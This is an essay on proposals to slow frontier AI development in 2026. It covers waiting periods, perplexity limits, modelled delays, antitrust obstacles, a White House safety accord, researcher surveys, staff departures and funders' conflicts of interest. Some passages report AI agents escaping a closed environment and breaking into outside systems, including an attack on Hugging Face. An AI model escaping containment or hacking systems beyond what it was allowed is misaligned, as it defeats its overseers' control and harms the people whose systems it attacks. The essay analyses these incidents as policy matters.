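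They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a probability of one in four to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would set a score that no model may go below. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

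Perplexity is easy to measure, but it fits Altman and Brockman's purpose poorly. People are bad at guessing the next word, so the score does not directly show how far a model exceeds them at anything else. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking, for example, with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is harsh but fair for now, since a limit without a number doesn't constrain anyone.

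### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project added the waiting periods and the pretraining delay to its forecasting model and looked at two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and so fully automates that research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
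|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone slips further because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the waits add up. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that its capability *x* doubles every four months because better AI does faster research. With a waiting period *W*, the AI doing the research is always the version from *W* earlier:

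d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*(*t* − *W*)

With a wait, capability still grows exponentially, but more slowly. Without one, it would double every four months, or three times in a year. A 14-day wait lengthens each doubling to about 4.3 months, so the third doubling arrives about four weeks late. With a 60-day wait, each doubling takes about 5.2 months and the third arrives about 3.6 months late. With a 90-day wait, each takes about 5.7 months and the third arrives about 5.2 months late.

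These results are close to the AI Futures Project's figures for white-collar work, partly by luck, because the choice of three doublings is arbitrary. For short waits, each doubling adds a delay of about 70% of one waiting period, however fast AI is improving, so a milestone ten doublings away would be delayed much more than one that is nearly here. A waiting period therefore causes a longer delay if it starts early.

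The pretraining delay is much longer than 14 days, yet the same model predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with existing AI models, and when the run starts in January they can use whatever they have learned since November. Anthropic mainly loses the new AI model's help with research for six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. At 25% faster, the loss is about ten days. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period slows every generation.

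Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges, so the real delays could be much shorter or longer. The figures for the 60 to 90-day wait also rest on the generous assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement to an AI model. If companies could avoid the rule by improving their models gradually, it would achieve less.

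The delay also has value beyond those two or three days. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from stealing its next model, it prevents a danger that has little to do with when AI reaches a milestone. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that moving so many researchers to safety work is also a sacrifice. It could slow Anthropic's progress more than the delay does, since those researchers would otherwise have been making models more capable.

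Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which can be true even if Lifland's estimate is right. He was comparing the delay with the gap between American companies, which is rarely more than a few months. A company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

### Handing the lead to others

Most objections to pacing are about those who don't slow down. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. In September, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed environment, and the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models in response. Constantin reported that OpenAI says the halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

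The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait would set a leading company back about two to four weeks, and that a 60- to 90-day wait would set it back 3.5 to 5 months by the later milestone. A company acting alone could probably absorb the shorter delay, but the longer one is roughly the whole gap between American companies. It is hard to imagine a company accepting that voluntarily for long, so the longer wait makes sense mainly as a law that binds everyone.

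A law would still bind only American companies. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is six months and Chinese companies do not slow down, the longer wait would reduce it to between one and two and a half months. If the lead is only three months, the low end of Casper and Mindermann's range, the wait would eliminate it. However, the AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to slow down too, which would preserve some of the lead.

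In September, Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and in November he argued that they could protect that lead in other ways. He supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Tighter controls would let democracies wait longer, but would also make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

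### The trouble with an agreement between rivals

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described one way companies could try to solve the problem among themselves. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume only after they have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

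Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay better models could look like one of these agreements, even if the companies' motives were good, because customers would get the models later and no company would have to fear losing customers to the others. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could impose the same waiting period on everyone, which would avoid the problem because the companies would not be agreeing to anything, or it could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Until it does either, each company can slow down alone or follow general standards, but a joint timetable for new models would be legally risky.

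Critics also suspect the companies' motives. On the day of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance when large companies support safety requirements that small rivals cannot afford.

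The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. But a company that wanted only protection would not ask for what Amodei proposed in November. He thinks that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Companies seeking regulatory capture usually want a single weak rule that settles their obligations. Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its own model less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when new investors were unlikely to welcome a delay. The step was small, and favourable publicity may have partly compensated for it. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence against the suspicion, because it followed a failure that the company had to investigate anyway.

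China raised a similar suspicion about the United States when it called the September warnings a Cold War tactic. Amodei gave some grounds for that suspicion by asking for both coordination with China and export controls against it in the same plan. He would answer that a deal requires pressure, and that American companies cannot safely wait for a government that may not want a deal.

### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

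The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall well short. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and in November he said little about international agreements. Lifland replies that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with China.

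They disagree mainly about how long it will take to solve alignment. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei suggested in September, the United States might gain much of that time from its own lead and from tighter chip controls. The AI Futures Project does not expect that within a year or two researchers will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. On that view, a five-month delay is welcome but leaves most of the danger.

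The two sides also differ on how to approach China. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

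A pause would be a much clearer signal than a 14-day wait. It would also use up the lead while the talks went on, and a Chinese government that expected to catch up in six months might let them drag on. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could resume development if the talks failed, but it would have a smaller lead to use for safety.

### What was in place by December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
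|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Anthropic is adopting it as an experiment |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed for a federal law |
| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic will start in January at the earliest |
| Caps on computing power for AI research | Proposed by the AI Futures Project |
| Limits on superintelligence | Proposed by OpenAI, without a first threshold |
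| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies have promised them voluntarily |
| American and Chinese channel for AI incidents | Both governments agreed in September to set it up |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made their promise on 29 September, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers today's AI. Its name uses "super intelligence" because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it too, and have independent board members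 oversee all of this. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other systems, as models from several of the signatories had recently done.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside audits could make a later slowdown easier to enforce, but the four layers do not require anyone to slow down. The case for self-policing also weakened on the 29th. While Altman was on stage presenting new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

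Four days earlier, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House had announced an agreement with China to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day, and the two governments planned another exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. The agreement is a modest start on Amodei's third step, since neither government committed to limiting its AI or letting the other inspect it.

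## How researchers and funders have received these strategies

Many AI researchers share the companies' wish to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority could include both people who would be satisfied with Amodei's waiting periods and people who want MIRI's halt.

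Opinion was more evenly split three years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 35% wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27% thought the pace was right, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as wanted "much slower" progress. The 2023 and 2026 surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the shift could be smaller than it looks.

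### How worried AI researchers are

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round of the same series. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to promote their employer's products can't explain the result.

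For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all ranked higher. In answer to a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

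These results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, as though their expertise let them predict it. Their own survey question allowed only one worry per person, so it cannot show how many people also take extinction seriously. They emailed 99,516 authors and got usable answers from about 4%, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

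They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The question is more relevant to racing than any in the two larger surveys, but it doesn't mention rivals.

### Safety specialists and company staff

There is less evidence of what safety specialists think of these strategies. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society about proposed safety practices, and 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it. A company could do this while still racing to develop advanced AI first, so the result is little evidence of what the experts think of first-mover strategies.

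Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

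Petitions give some idea of what company staff will support in public. The July employees' letter, which asked for tools to pace AI development, eventually gathered 1,171 signatures. Far fewer staff signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. By the following month, 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, and none of those companies' leaders had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The head of the Chinese company z.AI did sign.

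The July letter asked for much less and came after nine more months of rapid progress. Several company leaders had also signed it, which made it safer for their staff to sign. So the gap does not show that only 15 people would support a prohibition if they could answer anonymously.

Nobody appears to have published a survey about pivotal acts. Critch said he had heard the argument for force from dozens of people, but he was recalling conversations. Researchers who favour an agreed slowdown would presumably prefer it to one company's use of force, but it is unclear what they would accept if agreement failed, the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

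### Whether to work at a frontier company

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

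Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger largely agreed with Coxon about the danger but, unlike Coxon, stayed in his job.

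Joe Benton took a middle position. He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR, which evaluates companies from outside. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

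In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says every American company claims that it must reach advanced AI first because only it would use the technology morally, and he rejects that claim.

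The argument for staying resembles the argument for founding a careful company. If a careful employee leaves, the company can hire someone who worries less. If hundreds leave, the company may slow down, but those who remain will be the least inclined to object when something goes wrong. The effect of leaving also depends on the type of work. Coxon had been making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into the race. An alignment researcher who leaves takes away safety work as well, unless they can do it as effectively elsewhere.

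Bengio has a personal stake in the answer because he wants some of these people to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. But he has good evidence that some people stay without carefully weighing the decision. Coxon described to Time an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. People who think this way may not notice when the reasons for staying no longer apply.

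### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

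Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Verdon disagree sharply about what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement shows a shared judgment of one company but little about which strategy its signers prefer.

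Some of the organisers and signers have links to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which Hendrycks has advised, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Most of the academics have no such links. The statement doesn't claim that OpenAI or Google is safer. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but objects that Anthropic alone presents itself as an AI safety company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further. He said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". One reason to think so would be that Anthropic is leading the race.

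According to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Responding to wider criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision.

Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, when he answered an earlier critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June. Amodei thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited the company's strict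 safeguards against biological weapons, which rivals use as a selling point against it, and its part in California's SB 53.

If his account is right, Anthropic's concern for safety is more than branding, but that does not answer the complaint about racing. Amodei said in the same post that the race to the top works only for a company at the frontier, and Anthropic could have made every costly decision on his list while trying to stay there.

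Soares makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a law to slow frontier AI development and announced the delay to his company's next model. Those steps partly meet Soares's standard, but Soares wants a worldwide halt, which Amodei still opposes.

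### Researchers who reject the premise

Other researchers think arguing about who should reach superintelligence first is a distraction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this case in a 2025 essay describing AI as "normal technology". They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to respond with ordinary regulation, security and competition. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with failures.

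If they are right, no developer's lead will give it power over everyone else, and neither a pivotal act nor a treaty to halt development makes sense. O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see the technology roughly this way, since so few named superintelligence as their main worry. In the survey of the professional society's members, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

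Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics and took over a growing share of AI research. Those advances are strong evidence against expecting slow progress in AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence against the claim that institutions adopt AI slowly, which concerns hospitals and courts more than laboratories. But AI companies have adopted AI quickly, and recursive self-improvement requires fast adoption only within those companies.

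Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection. She says Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on future catastrophes and given too little attention to the harm AI does today, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. A company could address both kinds of harm, but one that justifies its speed by the need to win a race may be tempted to treat harm to people today as minor.

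*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least concerned about catastrophe. This does not prove that reading the arguments would convince the sceptics, because people who already worry are more likely to read about safety, and some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, know the arguments well and still disagree.

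### Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI

Donors who feared advanced AI faced the same choice as researchers, and one of them used a grant to gain a role inside an AI lab. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board.

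OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership. Although it expected the money itself to do some good, Open Philanthropy wrote in its published explanation that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, particularly the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

The foundation also disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. These ties gave the foundation unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder to judge the grant independently.

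Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger, argued within weeks that OpenAI must be getting something of value besides Open Philanthropy's $30 million in return for the board seat, such as the foundation's support. He reasoned that $30 million was too little to buy such influence, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Most of the pledged money never arrived, however. OpenAI later said that it had received about $130.5 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter. The money therefore mattered more than Hoffman thought, which strengthens a different criticism, that a foundation worried about AI helped build the company that later set off the commercial race.

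The influence did not last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife and several colleagues had founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023. Staff and investors forced his return within days, and Toner left the board. Safety-minded directors had a formal vote on who ran the company, but they could not enforce their decision because by then OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and its employees' loyalty. The grant failed as a way to control a leading developer, though nobody can say whether OpenAI would have been less careful without it.

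### Smaller grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy was much more hesitant about MIRI. It gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 but published strong reservations about its research. The foundation said its advisers saw MIRI's papers as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the dangers of AI long before others did.

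A very favourable outside review of one MIRI result helped change Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI, and in 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave about $2.1 million more in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, with part of the 2020 grant coming from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. Together with an earlier grant, these come to about $14 million, less than half of what OpenAI received in a single grant.

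The reservations about MIRI's research look reasonable in hindsight, since MIRI later said that its main research programme had largely failed. They are less relevant to its work since 2024, because judging a draft treaty requires more knowledge of inspections and diplomacy than of mathematics.

### Safety donors who own part of Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, who later helped propose MAIM. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to AI safety, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

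Tallinn soon voiced doubts, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that founding one was also "proliferation". The same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. An investor who fears AI may hope to replace investors who care less about safety, but this helps only if the company would have raised the money anyway. Otherwise, the investor has helped to create another competitor.

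The shares have since become very valuable. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Nolan, and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A 0.1% stake was therefore worth about $1.76 billion at first and about $1 billion nine days later, which is still 33 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Suppose a donor with $1 billion of Anthropic shares is deciding whether to fund a campaign for a halt to AI development. If the campaign succeeded and the shares fell by 10%, the donor would lose $100 million. The donor may sincerely ignore this, but charities hoping for the donor's money also know about the shares and may soften their criticism without being asked.

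Giving the shares away solves only part of the problem. Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so he no longer stands to profit from it personally. The nonprofit would still have less to give if Anthropic slowed down and its shares fell. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would remove that incentive, but the nonprofit would miss any later gains.

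The conflict of interest is likely to grow. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. If much of this money goes to AI safety, the field's largest funder will be the company it most needs to examine. Donors could reduce the danger by letting independent trustees choose the grants, and by committing the money years in advance so that charities could criticise Anthropic without losing it.

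Donors' investments don't necessarily determine what they support. Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, offered to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised in its fundraiser at the end of 2025. MIRI wanted $6 million, partly to campaign for a treaty that would stop Anthropic from building its most valuable future products.

### What the main funders back now

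Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, described its AI priorities that autumn as helping outsiders see what developers are doing, designing technical and policy safeguards, and training more people to work on the risks. Earlier that year it offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The foundation no longer relies on a seat inside one company, and most of this work would be useful whether AI development races, slows or stops. But technical research can also make it easier for companies to continue developing AI, a complaint Bengio makes about the companies' own safety work.

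Campaigns for a pause or a treaty have relied more on other donors. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and Tegmark helped to found, organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Its largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. He favours defensive technology, which is a slightly different strategy from the one the institute campaigns for.

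Governments have begun to pay for an alternative to the frontier companies. Canada and Germany committed CAN$300 million to LawZero, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio values this at more than US$200 million, over six times the OpenAI grant, and says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. LawZero has no shareholders, so its promise to put safety first is easier to believe than a company's. But Bengio describes LawZero as "running our own race". If its methods produce highly capable AI, it will have to decide how much to share with less careful developers.
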